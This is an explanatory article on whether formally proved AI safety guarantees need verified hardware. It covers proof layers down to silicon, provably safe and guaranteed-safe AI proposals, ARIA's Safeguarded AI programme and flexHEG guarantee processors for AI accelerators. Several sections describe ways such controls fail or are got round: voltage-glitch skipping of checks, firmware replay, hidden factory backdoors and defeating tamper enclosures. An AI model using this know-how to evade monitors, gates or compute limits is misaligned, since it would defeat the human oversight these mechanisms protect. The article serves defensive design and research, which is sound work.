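# Do provable AI safety guarantees need hardware that is verified end to end?

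## How a proof about an AI system comes to depend on a chip

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a model of a system meets a written specification. Engineers have applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic code, and in recent years several researchers have proposed applying it to artificial intelligence. Some want AI systems that come with a proof of safe behaviour. Others want AI chips that enforce agreements on their own use, for instance by blocking training runs that no regulator has licensed. Both groups assume that the computer does what its program specifies. That assumption usually holds, but a proof about a program cannot establish it, because the proof does not cover the chip that runs the program.

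### What a proof covers

A small program that controls access to a computer might be required to refuse any request that lacks a valid digital signature. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A common signature format is 64 bytes long, which allows 2^512 different values for every request, so a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them. *Goedel-Code-Prover Hierarchical Proof Search for Open State-of-the-Art Code Verification* (Li, Yang and colleagues) points out that tests never cover every input. A proof does, because it is derived from the program's text without running the program.

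The proof needs something to prove, and that is the specification: a precise statement of what the program may and may not do. For the signature program it could read

∀ r, s: Runs(r, s) ⇒ Valid(k, r, s)

or, in words, whenever the program carries out a request r that arrived with signature s, then s is a valid signature on r under the public key k. This looks airtight and has at least two holes. A program that refuses everything satisfies it, so a useful specification also has to require that valid requests go through. And it contains nothing about time. An eavesdropper who records a signed request on Monday can send it again on Friday, and the program will carry it out in full accordance with its specification. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, draws the practical consequence that a proof is only as good as the statement it proves. In the project that paper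 describes, AI agents wrote the proofs and no human reviewed them, but a human still had to read the statements.

The proof is about a mathematical model of the machine. The model treats memory as a function from addresses to bytes and leaves out physical faults such as wear and leaking charge. Whether the theorem applies to a particular machine depends on how well that machine matches the model.

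The example resembles real work. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) verified a server that changes a single bit of state in response to authenticated network messages. Their theorem connects the server's machine code and the network packets to a mathematical specification of elliptic-curve cryptography, the family of public-key methods the server uses.

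### From the safety claim down to silicon

Between "nobody uses this computer without permission" and a piece of silicon lie several layers, and each owes something to the layer above it.

The specification turns the safety claim into a formula. Besides the replayed request, the obvious way for this step to fail is a stolen key, because the thief's signatures are valid and the formula doesn't distinguish them from the owner's.

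The layer below the specification is the source program, which a person or an AI writes in a language such as C. Most proofs about software show that this program meets its specification. Such a proof relies on a mathematical account of what each construct in the language means, and that account can be wrong.

A compiler then translates the source into machine code, the numbers that a processor reads as instructions. The machine code should do only what the source allows, but a faulty optimisation could delete the signature check by wrongly treating its result as unused. Some compilers are proved not to make such mistakes, and the best known is CompCert, which compiles a large subset of C. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined where errors could still lead to wrong code. The possible places range from the models of the source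 and target languages to the way the compiler calls outside algorithms. Even if the compiler makes no error, somebody could load different bytes into memory. The theorem about the original bytes would still be true, but it would not apply to the program that runs.

Machine code has meaning only relative to an instruction set architecture (ISA), the written specification of what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. x86 and the open standard RISC-V are two examples. The signature program depends on the ISA's rule for the branch instruction, which must jump to the code that refuses when the check has returned "invalid". The danger is that the formal version of the ISA used in the proof differs from the chip designers' understanding of it.

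The register-transfer level (RTL) describes the chip's logic clock cycle by clock cycle, usually in the Verilog language. It must produce the effects the ISA specifies, but the designers can choose how. Most processors start later instructions before finishing earlier ones. If the logic that cancels this early work has a mistake, an interrupt at the wrong moment might let the "accept" path run to completion.

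Software tools turn the RTL into a network of logic gates, and a bug in those tools can change the logic. A factory then turns the gates into transistors and wires. The gates work as designed only if a voltage above some threshold counts as a one and stays a one until the next clock tick. A manufacturing defect can break this condition, as can a stray particle that flips the bit that records the result "invalid", or a person who physically tampers with the circuit.

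### How the layer proofs join

Nobody proves all of this in one piece. The usual method is refinement, which Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, define as the requirement that every behaviour of the implementation be a possible behaviour of the specification. Write B(X) for the set of all behaviours of layer X and S for the set of behaviours that the specification permits. Three separate proofs might then establish

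B(program) ⊆ S
B(machine code) ⊆ B(program)
B(circuit) ⊆ B(machine code)

and it follows at once that B(circuit) ⊆ S. Suppose the circuit did carry out an unsigned request. That behaviour would have to be among the machine code's behaviours, therefore among the program's, therefore in S, and S contains no such thing.

*Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) proves every step from source code to circuit for a program that counts words. One theorem establishes that the source program, written in a language called CakeML, produces the right count. Another, which covers every CakeML program, guarantees that the compiled code does only what the source does, except that it may run out of memory and stop early, after a correct beginning. The researchers ran the compiler inside the proof software to obtain the actual bytes, and proved that the small routines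 for input and output work under the same ISA. They also proved that, for any number of instructions the ISA model executes, the circuit of their processor, Silver, reaches the matching state after some larger number of clock cycles, since one instruction takes several cycles. They combined these results into a single theorem that a circuit in Verilog outputs the right number of words, provided the right bytes are in memory at the start and the input is not too long.

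The exception for running out of memory would not undermine the signature rule, because a program that has stopped carries out no requests. But the program would also leave requests with valid signatures unanswered, which would matter a good deal to the people who sent them.

Refinement preserves rules about what a system may do in any single run, but it does not in general preserve secrecy. Suppose the signature program also signs its replies with its own secret key. The ISA may let a processor handle an interrupt after any of several instructions, and Lau and colleagues describe a processor that takes the interrupt immediately if and only if some secret bit is set. The ISA permits every run of that processor, yet anyone who can time the interrupt can learn the bit, which could be part of the key. The leak shows up only when runs with different secrets are compared. Lau and colleagues therefore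 require such choices to depend only on public information, which makes the theorem stronger but harder to prove.

### When a joint is only assumed

Suppose one team proves the signature program correct on the assumption that the checking routine returns 1 for a valid signature and 0 for an invalid one. A second team proves the routine correct, but their routine returns 0 for success, as many C functions do. Both proofs are valid, yet the combined program carries out forged requests and refuses genuine ones.

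Erbsen argues in *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components* that verifying neighbouring components separately does not rule out bugs in their interaction. Erbsen favours proving both components correct against one formal statement of their interface, then proving a theorem about the whole system that no longer mentions the interface.

Earlier versions of the CakeML compiler's top-level theorem carried a long assumption about the underlying machine: that the code is in the right place, pointers fall on word boundaries, and system calls behave as modelled. When Lööw and colleagues set out to prove that Silver meets this assumption, they found that the part about pointers was inconsistent. No machine can satisfy an inconsistent condition, so the theorem, read literally, applied to no machine. The error was easy to fix, but even in a carefully verified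 compiler, it was found only because somebody tried to replace the assumption with a proof.

Assumptions about hardware are especially easy to get wrong because chip makers publish so little to check them against. Galois, a company that builds high-assurance systems, states in its project description *SHAVE* that the vast majority of hardware comes with no formal guarantee about its behaviour, so engineers who build on it have to rely on assumptions. One verified cryptographic library assumes that multiplication always takes the same time, but Lau and colleagues note that this is false on some ARM and i386 processors.

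A gap between the proofs for two parts of a system does no harm if someone notices and closes it. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) describes a device that reports to a distant party what software it holds. The designers used a cryptographic routine that was already proved, but the proof did not cover wiping the secret key from memory afterwards. They had a hardware module do this, then proved that the properties of the hardware and the software together imply the security of the whole system.

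### What is left to trust

The trusted computing base, a term from computer security, is everything outside a proof that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Buiras and Palmskog (2020) teach in *Interactive Theorem Proving and Program Verification* that, for a proof about software, it typically includes at least the processor. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report a much newer proof of core protections in the messaging app Signal. That proof stops at machine instructions, so its trusted computing base also includes the processor.

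Joining proofs shrinks the trusted base. Once a program's proof and a processor's proof meet at the same formal ISA, nobody needs to trust that ISA any more. If it described addition wrongly, a circuit proved to match it would add wrongly in exactly the way the program's proof allowed for, and the final answer would still be right. People still have to trust the specification of what the program should do, the model of the hardware at the lowest level, and the software that checks the proofs. In the *Granite* work, the trusted base initially includes about 700 lines of ISA contract, models of memory and of the outside world, the core of the proof checker, and 200 lines of code that print the circuit as Verilog. Joining the processor's proof to a program's proof removes the 700 lines.

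An end-to-end verified stack is a system with one connected proof running from the program's specification down to the processor's circuit description. Such stacks exist for small processors, including Silver. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) presents another, which covers the application, device drivers, compiler and a RISC-V processor. These proofs stop at the circuit description, so the tools that turn it into gates, the chip itself and the memory beside it all remain in the trusted base. Hickey went further, using automated equivalence checks down to the gates, but the checks run in separate tools whose results the main proof checker cannot confirm. The first physical chip is not due until May 2027.

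### The chips that run AI

Processors like Silver are too slow to train large AI models. Silver needs about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds. AI developers train and run large models on accelerators, chips built for large matrix calculations, such as GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units).

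An accelerator differs from the processors with end-to-end proofs in how it works as well as in size. Silver finishes one instruction before it begins the next, while an accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units working at once. A large body of vendor software schedules how data reaches those units from fast memory. The units work mostly on short floating-point numbers and round after each operation, so adding the same list in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Integer addition has only one correct result, but someone has to decide which results count as correct for a matrix product on an accelerator before anyone can prove that the accelerator computes it correctly.

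### Design errors, random faults and attacks

Hardware can betray a correct program for quite different reasons, and the remedies have little in common.

A design error is a mistake in the chip's logic. For example, the circuit that compares signatures might skip the last byte whenever the memory responds late. Every copy of the chip has the same mistake, so cross-checking against a second identical chip won't reveal it. This is the failure that formal verification can rule out, to the extent that the specification covers it.

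Random physical faults affect one chip at one moment, such as when a particle flips a bit, a wire ages, or a marginal transistor fails in the heat. A proof about RTL doesn't cover these faults because its model doesn't include particles or heat. Engineers estimate how often they occur and add spare bits or duplicate circuits to catch them. Duplication does help here, since two chips will rarely have the same fault at the same moment.

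An attacker can choose when and where to cause a fault. Dropping the supply voltage for a few billionths of a second, just as the signature program reaches its branch instruction, may make the processor skip the refusal. An average failure rate means little here, because someone who knows how to cause a fault can produce it on demand, even if it happens by accident only once in a century. The theorem in *Granite* covers an attacker who watches and drives the chip's digital connections at every clock cycle. It does not cover power measurements, radio emissions or physical access.

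The categories overlap in one place, because an attacker can exploit a weakness in a chip's design through software without touching the chip. Spectre and Meltdown did this to extract secrets from processors that executed instructions speculatively. Those processors followed their ISA, which didn't specify timing. A proof against a specification that also covered timing would have helped, but it would not help against the voltage attack.

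Whether an AI guarantee needs verified hardware depends on what it guarantees. If the program that checks signatures runs on its own small processor, with memory that the accelerator cannot reach, a wrong matrix product cannot make it accept a forged request. The same error could invalidate a claim about what the AI model will answer. The more exact question is which parts of the hardware need a proof of correctness, for which claim, and to what level of confidence.

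## What proposals for provably safe AI ask of hardware

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the most demanding proposal, which calls for proofs almost everywhere. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that people can keep control of AI more intelligent than themselves only if they refuse to run it without a mathematical proof that it meets human requirements. They reason that intelligence doesn't help anyone prove a falsehood, and that a proof is easy to check even though finding it may take a superhuman machine. They cite a proof checker for the Metamath system that is only 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

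### From proof-carrying code to GPUs that refuse

The proposal starts from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy some specification. The recipient checks the proof before running the program and doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. Necula's first applications were modest, such as showing that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to AI systems, because AI can now look for proofs that no human could find. The AI may write both the code and the proof, while people keep control of the specification and the checker.

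Some proponents of provably safe AI expect that most of the deployed code will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would write conventional software directly or extract it from what a trained network has learned. If that worked, the hardware would be easier to verify, because a conventional program usually has a well-defined correct output. However, nobody has yet converted a large language model into ordinary code.

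Provable contracts apply the same idea to physical actions. Secure hardware checks that a proposed action meets a formal specification before the action takes place. The evidence it checks might be a digital signature, a proof attached to a program, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Provable contracts are modeled on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that move money when coded conditions hold. Higher-level contracts would govern changes to other contracts, for example by specifying a voting procedure.

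Provably compliant hardware is any physical device that operates under such a contract. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. To stop such an attack, they would put a check at every stage. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety before starting, and even the chip factories would have to pass safety checks before selling GPUs.

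The GPUs could run only proof-carrying code that met their specification, and software could not bypass this restriction. It need not slow the machine down much, because the operating system could keep a record of the proofs it had already checked. That record would also have to be trusted, since a single corrupted entry would let in an unchecked program. The same hardware could enforce an expiry date or a permitted location, or stop working unless it received a steady supply of cryptographic tokens from a regulator. The expiry date would depend on the reliability of the chip's clock, and the location limit on that of its satellite receiver.

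### What was missing

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that much of this did not exist when they wrote. Their paper ends with a list of challenge problems, several of which concern the foundations of the hardware they propose.

Proposals for provably safe AI ask for a formalism for compliant hardware to match the one that already exists for software. Any physical system only approximates a computation, so someone has to bound the error and work out how it affects the system's behaviour. For a chip, this would mean showing how often a voltage that should count as a one could fall below the threshold, over the full range of temperatures and supply voltages.

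Tegmark and Omohundro also ask for provable tamper detection, meaning a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack, using sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure, acceleration, and electric and magnetic fields. This is a very demanding requirement. Many secure devices erase their cryptographic keys when they sense an intrusion, which engineers call zeroisation. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker who only wants to disable the device can trigger this erasure deliberately.

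A contract can refer to the state of the world only through sensor measurements, so an attacker who controls a camera's video stream can satisfy the contract with false pictures. Several sensors can check one another, but in 2023 there was no formal framework for determining how much confidence this should give.

The last gap is that a proof about a chip's RTL cannot reveal changes made at the factory after the design is finished. One such change could be a tiny hidden capacitor, which researchers have shown can gain charge each time a rare instruction runs and eventually open a backdoor. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for chips designed so that the available instruments are guaranteed to find such changes on inspection.

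These are large omissions, because the claim that a provable contract makes violations physically impossible depends on solving all of these problems for the device that enforces the contract.

### Does a missing proof mean there is an attack?

Why insist on proof at all, if the hardware is so hard to get right? Tegmark and Omohundro reply with an argument from Gödel's completeness theorem. Kurt Gödel showed that if a statement φ is true in every model of a set of axioms T, then φ has a formal proof from T:

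if every model of T satisfies φ, then T ⊢ φ

In logic, a "model" of a theory T is any mathematical structure in which T's axioms are true, so if a statement φ has no proof in T, at least one model violates it. Tegmark and Omohundro add that computers have only finitely many states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

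This argument depends on the machine having a finite number of states. Otherwise, the model that violates φ might be a structure that corresponds to no real machine. Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements about the whole numbers have no proof from a given set of axioms. "This program is safe at step n, for every n" could be such a statement. It would then fail only in structures that contain extra, infinitely large "step numbers", which no real run of the program reaches, so an attacker could not exploit the failure.

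Tegmark and Omohundro are right that for a finite machine there is always either a proof or an attack, and this can be shown more directly, without Gödel. Let R be the set of states that the machine can reach from its starting state, whatever inputs it receives. If R contains a forbidden state, any sequence of inputs that leads there is an attack. If R contains no forbidden state, a list of the states in R is a proof, because anyone can check that the starting state is on the list, that every step from a listed state leads to a listed state, and that no forbidden state appears.

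But the list may be impossibly long. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. A short proof can often cover them all, but one may not exist. If engineers look for a proof and fail, they still don't know whether an attack exists, which is a good reason to be careful with a dangerous system.

A worse problem for hardware is that R is a set of states of the formal model. For example, the theorem that the signature program refuses forged requests remains true even when a voltage drop makes the real processor skip the refusal, because the model doesn't include that event.

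Write M for the set of steps that the model allows and P for the set of steps that the physical device can take, described in the model's terms. The proof applies to the device if

P ⊆ M

and no amount of reasoning about M alone can establish this. The evidence has to come from physics, from measurement and from control over how the chip was made. The completeness argument is silent about any behaviour in P that is missing from M. A mismatch in the other direction is safer but can also mislead. A cautious model may allow steps that the device can never take, and then a property can fail in the model although no real attack exists.

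*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which Omohundro and Tegmark coauthored, acknowledges that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The paper proposes a hierarchy of provably compliant components, starting with simple sensors, memory devices and microprocessors. Each component would come with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. A chip would then provably implement the digital model that the software proofs rely on.

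This is the right kind of answer because it replaces an assumption with a proof, as joining a program's proof to a processor's proof does. But it also needs a model, in this case of the physics. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even perfect knowledge of physical laws would not settle every safety question, such as whether a molecule is toxic to human cells, because the answer also depends on initial conditions that people must infer from observation. The same difficulty applies to chips, since no one can work out from the laws of electromagnetism whether the factory added a capacitor. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that using models built up from physical laws would take an immense amount of computation. Neither paper contains such a proof for an actual chip.

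### Guarantees with numbers in them

Guaranteed safe AI, the subject of the 2024 paper, is a broader family of approaches than Tegmark and Omohundro's original proposal. A system qualifies if it has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how well the system satisfies the specification, assuming the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to cover the AI agent together with its physical, hardware and software components.

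The formal version of the definition is a tuple

⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩

Here π is the AI's policy, which maps everything it has observed and done so far to probabilities for its next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns the policy a score between 0 and 1 within that world model, and the verifier V computes or estimates the score. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

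This tuple does not include the hardware that runs the policy. The policy π is a mathematical function, and a faulty chip computes a slightly different function. A guarantee about π therefore covers the real machine only if the world model includes the ways the hardware can fail. The definition allows for this, because it requires the world model to cover every future effect of the AI system that matters to the specification, and to be conservative where feasible.

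Besides an absolute proof, Dalrymple and colleagues accept as a guarantee a reliable upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, and in some cases an estimate that converges on the right answer as the verifier gets more computing time. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and want at least level 8, at which a test run for a finite time has a known limit on what it leaves uncovered. A proof that failure is impossible within the world model is level 9.

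Probability bounds suit hardware much better than absolute claims, because no chip has a failure rate of zero. One proposal has a footnote about a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy is proved safe in that model for n steps, it should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million, this is about 99.9 per cent for a thousand steps but only 37 per cent for a million. Engineers can estimate such an ε for random faults, but they can hardly do so for deliberate attacks.

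Besides proofs made in advance, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the AI while it runs and disabling it if the world stops matching the model used in the proof. A self-driving car can't just switch off its controller on a motorway, so it also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Operators could also approve an AI for only a limited period, which shortens the time the proof has to cover. These precautions make the proof easier, but the monitor, switch and backup controller add hardware that has to work in an emergency. A backup that shares a power supply with the main controller may fail along with it.

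One of the paper's examples is a data centre that must respect legal limits on computing and keep out unauthorised programs. The world model in this example includes cryptographically secured hardware, so the security of the chips is one of the assumptions. A verifier could therefore prove that the data centre's schedule obeys the limits without establishing that the chips enforce it. Elsewhere, the paper is more ambitious and lists AI hardware with a provable geographical limit, expiry date or remote kill switch among the projects that could succeed soon, even if the grander parts of the agenda fail.

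### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has spent more than two years trying to turn these ideas into working tools. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, was the programme's original director. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its proposed actions.

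ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped a machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed (ARIA, 2025). Most of the AI capabilities it was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably have found no team worth funding. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who is now the director, reports that £18 million moved from that phase to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids and made cybersecurity the main application. Dalrymple remains a technical adviser, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

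The new plan gives hardware a limited place. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that proofs should extend from source code to compiled programs, then to the ISA and ultimately towards RTL, because attackers can still operate in any layer below the one that has a proof. ARIA admits that this is not yet feasible with existing tools. Most ISAs exist only as prose documents, hundreds of pages long and ambiguous in places. Researchers are still working out formal rules for how processors share memory, and proof effort has scaled poorly with system size.

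The call also excludes supply-chain compromise and physical side channels, which leak information through things like power consumption. One of its sample projects, a verified server for TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, leaves hardware entirely out of scope. ARIA is now backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Ammann lists processor and RTL verification among many possible applications. Neither the thesis nor the call requires anyone to show that a manufactured chip implements its digital model.

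### Four jobs for a chip

All these proposals depend on hardware, but for very different jobs. For example, a laboratory might use an AI model, running on thousands of accelerators in a distant data centre, to design DNA sequences, and a synthesiser in the laboratory to make them. Before the synthesiser made a sequence, a screening program would compare it with a list of dangerous ones.

Suppose an AI has proved that the screening program never approves a sequence on the list, and the laboratory checks this proof before installing the program. The laboratory needs to trust only the chips that run the proof checker and store its result. The accelerators that found the proof could be faulty or even malicious, since a bad proof should fail the check. The check isn't urgent, so the laboratory can also repeat it on processors from different manufacturers. Accepting a bad proof would still be serious,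 because everyone who relied on the result would install a program with a false guarantee.

ARIA expects AI systems that search for proofs to find any loophole in the checker, so it suggests verifying the checker itself. Its call mentions Candle, a verified proof checker compiled to machine code with CakeML. Lööw and colleagues connected the same compiler to their Silver processor, so most of the parts for a proof checker verified down to its circuit description exist, although Silver would be very slow for large proofs.

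A checked proof does not make the synthesiser run the program correctly, so the synthesiser needs a gate, a processor inside it that runs the screening program and releases the chemicals only if the sequence passes. The trusted computing base now includes this processor, its memory, the stored list and the wiring that prevents anyone from bypassing the gate. It also includes a clock if the rule mentions a date, and a location receiver if the rule mentions a place. The accelerators stay outside this base if they can reach the chemicals only through the gate. The gate could cause irreversible harm within hours by wrongly approving a sequence. A wrong refusal would delay this laboratory's work, but in a car or a power grid it could be dangerous too.

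How much a gate guarantees depends on what it checks. In ARIA's example, every output of an AI must pass through a fixed chain of filters. The proof would show that no output can avoid the filters, but not that the filters make good decisions. Suppose one of the laboratory's filters is a neural network, running on an accelerator, that judges whether an unfamiliar sequence looks dangerous. The gate alone can support the claim that every sequence was checked, but the claim that nothing dangerous got through also depends on the accelerator. One solution is for the large machine to produce a certificate that a small trusted chip could check. Ammann describes a certificate as a compact mathematical object that is much easier to check than to find.

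The synthesiser may also contain a recorder, which logs every sequence and signs the log with a secret key so that an inspector can verify it later. Inspectors must trust the chip that measures and signs, its key and the connection through which it observes the machine. A missing entry can hide a violation, and a false one can lead inspectors to investigate an innocent laboratory. The inspector usually has time to compare the log with other evidence, such as purchases of chemicals. Such records could be valuable between rivals. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that several nuclear treaties became possible largely because each side could verify the other's actions.

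Finally, somebody might claim that the AI model itself never proposes a dangerous sequence. This claim depends on all the accelerators in the data centre (the workload hardware), their memory and the links between them. One wrong multiplication often won't change the output, but it could lead the model to propose a different sequence. An absolute guarantee has to rule out such faults, although a probability bound can allow for them. If the synthesiser has a reliable gate, a bad proposal leads only to a refused order.

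| Role | Claim | Hardware that must be trusted | Cost of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | The proof of the screening program is valid | The computers that check the proof | A false guarantee for every user, until someone checks again |
| Gate | The synthesiser makes only approved sequences | A small processor, its memory, and any clock or sensor in the rule | Immediate and perhaps irreversible harm, or a halt |
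| Recorder | The log is complete and genuine | The chip that measures and signs, and its view of the machine | A hidden violation or a false accusation |
| Workload | The model never proposes a dangerous sequence | Every accelerator, memory chip and link that affects the output | Anything from nothing to a harmful action, if no gate stops it |

The proposals differ in how much hardware must be trusted. A proof checked in advance requires the least, one or two ordinary computers. A gate requires more, with a small device at every point where the AI can act. A claim about the model's own behaviour requires the most, an entire data centre.

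Tegmark and Omohundro's GPU combines two of these jobs in one chip. To guarantee that it runs only certified code, people would have to trust the parts that load programs, protect memory and record which proofs have passed, but not the thousands of arithmetic units. FlexHEG, a later design, moves the gate onto a separate small processor beside the accelerator. Trustworthy gates are enough for the geographical limits, kill switches and locked DNA synthesisers that Tegmark and Omohundro propose. But they also want the certified code to carry a proof of what it will do, for example that an AI never lies or never invents a bioweapon. If the arithmetic goes wrong, the chip is no longer running the program that the proof describes, so this proof-carrying AI needs a trustworthy accelerator as well.

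## Putting a small trusted processor beside an untrusted AI chip

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train an AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations without the other's consent. Each wants evidence that the other is complying, but neither wants foreign inspectors reading its code, and there may be no third party that both would trust to check. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal for the chips themselves to provide this evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes putting each AI accelerator in a tamper-protected enclosure with a small guarantee processor whose design anyone could inspect. The guarantee processor would monitor the accelerator and sign statements about its use. Owners or governments could also configure it to block work that breaks a rule.

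Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEG, originally wanted a device that enforced agreed rules entirely by itself, contained no software bugs and resisted all tampering, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not achieve this, because a chip cannot measure malicious intent and nobody could justify so much trust in a device before it had been widely used. They therefore expect occasional physical inspections, which require a register of chip owners and locations. Inspections somewhat relax the demands on the hardware, because inspectors may catch what a flawed device misses.

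### On the accelerator's data path

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several kinds of evidence that a guarantee processor could collect about the accelerator's work. The processor could read the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the accelerator, which holds the model's weights. It could also read network traffic, the accelerator's performance counters, its power consumption, and the kernels, the small programs that the accelerator receives as instructions. The kernels show what the accelerator did only if it follows instructions, and the counters are only as reliable as the circuits that produce them. Power consumption is harder to falsify but much less informative.

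The interlock is a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. It lets the guarantee processor read inputs, hold them back if necessary, and encrypt outputs so that only approved devices can use them. Petrie and Aarne argue that this makes robust verification possible without trusting the accelerator's internal operation.

The closer the interlock sits to the arithmetic, the faster it has to be. An Nvidia H100 GPU exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its HBM, 900 with neighbouring GPUs over Nvidia's NVLink connections, and 128 over PCIe, the standard connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 simple operations. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 such operations per second, so protecting all NVLink traffic would cost the equivalent of

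(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3 per cent

of its computing power. The same calculation gives 11 per cent for the HBM and 0.5 per cent for PCIe.

For an early version, they favour the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Operators can already replace it with another maker's card, as Amazon does. But in Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink without using these cards. An interlock on the card would miss that traffic, as well as instructions from a CPU on the accelerator's side of the card. One remedy is to enclose the whole rack and treat it as one large accelerator, but this leaves much more machinery inside the black box.

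### Signed claims and rule updates

To show that a training run stayed under the limit, the guarantee processors would issue signed receipts. A detailed receipt might state how many operations chips A, B and C each contributed to a result. The processors can add these up and sign a shorter statement that the result took fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing anything else about the run. The signature proves that the statement came from a device holding the right secret key, but not that the device measured correctly.

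If the next step would exceed the limit, the guarantee processor can block the data or restrict the accelerator's power. It can also stop the accelerator when a licence expires, for example after three months. Licences can arrive through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so the device needs no outgoing channel that could leak secrets.

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, its built-in software, and changing them requires a quorum. Let A be the set of authorised parties, h(F) a cryptographic fingerprint of the new firmware F, and σᵢ the signature from party i, whose public key is pkᵢ. The device accepts F if

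|{i ∈ A : Valid(pkᵢ, h(F), σᵢ)}| ≥ k

or, in words, if at least k different authorised parties have validly signed it. With two states and k = 2, each has a veto. An update can also change A and k, so an agreement between two states could later take in others.

Like the rule for the signature program, this condition permits replay. Firmware that both states signed two years ago still passes, even if someone has since found a security hole in it. Petrie and Aarne therefore also require rollback protection, in which the device stores a version number and rejects any older version.

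A permanent fallback version creates the opposite problem. Owners might want the right to return to a minimal set of rules whatever the quorum later decides, because this would protect them from arbitrary restrictions. But if that version had a flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

### When someone opens the enclosure

Sensors in the enclosure would detect intrusion, for instance by measuring the electrical properties of a fine conductive mesh in the walls. A battery would keep them running when the power is off. If they detected an attack, the device would wipe its secret keys and could no longer sign claims. It could also destroy the accelerator by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses or igniting a reactive material on the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

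Self-destruction is necessary only if the device has to enforce rules in future. If the states only want to verify past use, an enclosure that visibly shows tampering may be enough, provided inspectors check it in person.

The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, far more than is produced by the cryptographic devices such enclosures usually protect. Opening it for every repair would give an attacker many chances to tamper, because hardware fails often. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Petrie and Aarne think nation states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because stealing a model may require opening one enclosure, while evading a limit on training may require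 opening thousands.

### From custom silicon to software

Petrie and Aarne describe four versions, which trade security against speed of deployment. The most secure version builds the guarantee processor into the accelerator's chip or circuit board, where an attacker would find it hard to intercept signals or remove the processor. This requires the manufacturer's help and years of preparation. A retrofitted version adds a separate component, such as a modified network card, to existing machines. It can be deployed sooner and needs less help from the manufacturer, but an attacker can more easily disconnect it from the accelerator.

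A firmware version would use processors already on the GPU. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly each contain 10 to 40 small management cores that use the RISC-V instruction set. Some of them power the GPU System Processor, which has access to the whole GPU, including its memory controllers. According to Petrie and Aarne, the security logic on these cores appears to be formally verified. Their evidence is that Nvidia adopted SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs, so it concerns the cores' software and not their circuits. Nvidia would have to sign any new firmware, and outsiders would struggle to audit a proprietary chip.

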